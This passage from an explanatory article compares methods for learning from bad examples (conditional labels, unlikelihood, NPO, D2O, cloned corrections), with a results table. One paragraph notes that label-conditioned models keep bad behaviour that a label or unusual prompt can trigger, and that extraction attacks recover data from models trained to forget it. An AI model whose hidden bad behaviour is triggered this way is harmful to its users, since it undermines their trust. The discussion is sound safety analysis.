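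In the earlier state, the first action has six good examples and one bad, the second has three and two, and the third has one of each. Given the label "good", the policy learns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as if the engineer had cloned only the good examples, so the bad examples add nothing in that state. Any benefit from them comes from what the network learns about images, language or the task while predicting them and can reuse when the label is "good".

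The method depends on the network using the label. The frames where the car points at the verge included 10 good examples and 50 bad ones, so a network that ignored the label there would mostly copy the mistakes. In a state with only bad examples, the policy has to extrapolate from other states what the label "good" implies.

The main objection is that the model keeps the ability to behave badly. Someone who can change the label can ask for bad behaviour directly, and an unusual prompt might trigger it by accident.

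Pushing a model away from bad behaviour doesn't reliably remove the ability either. In Fabien Roger's experiment, penalising a model for producing passwords taught it something about them, and Zhang and colleagues cite attacks that extract data from models trained to forget it. A model also needs some knowledge of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This is a reasonable defence of using a label when the engineer controls it, as she would in a car. The defence is much weaker if she releases the model for anyone to run, and it fails if the purpose was to delete private data.

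### Comparing the methods

Even when the loss has a lower limit, the policy's output can keep drifting as the loss approaches that limit.

| Method | Information required | Does the loss have a lower limit? | Does it show where to go? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | bad actions, usually with good ones | yes | no | repeated phrases fell from 44.2% to 5.8% |
| NPO | bad answers, a reference policy and, for the best results, good data | yes | no | only method to pass the test for forgetting 10% of authors while largely keeping other abilities |
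| D2O | bad answers and a model that can write acceptable ones | yes | yes, towards the model's own answers | 61.8% win rate, against 32.4% for DPO on human pairs |
| Cloned corrections | the right action in the same state | yes | yes | 37% to 52% success on four robot tasks |
| Pairs | a bad action and a better one in the same state | yes | a direction, but no stopping point | 12% to 54% on the same tasks, depending on the corrections |
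| CLIC | repeated corrections | yes | yes, towards a range of actions | more robust to noisy corrections, according to Li and colleagues |
| Product of experts | failed runs and a policy with known probabilities | it multiplies probabilities instead of minimising a loss | only towards options the policy already has | 0% to 60% on a simulated obstacle, with ten runs per test |
| Conditional training | a good or bad label on every example | yes | only where good examples exist | none of the studies in this table tested it |
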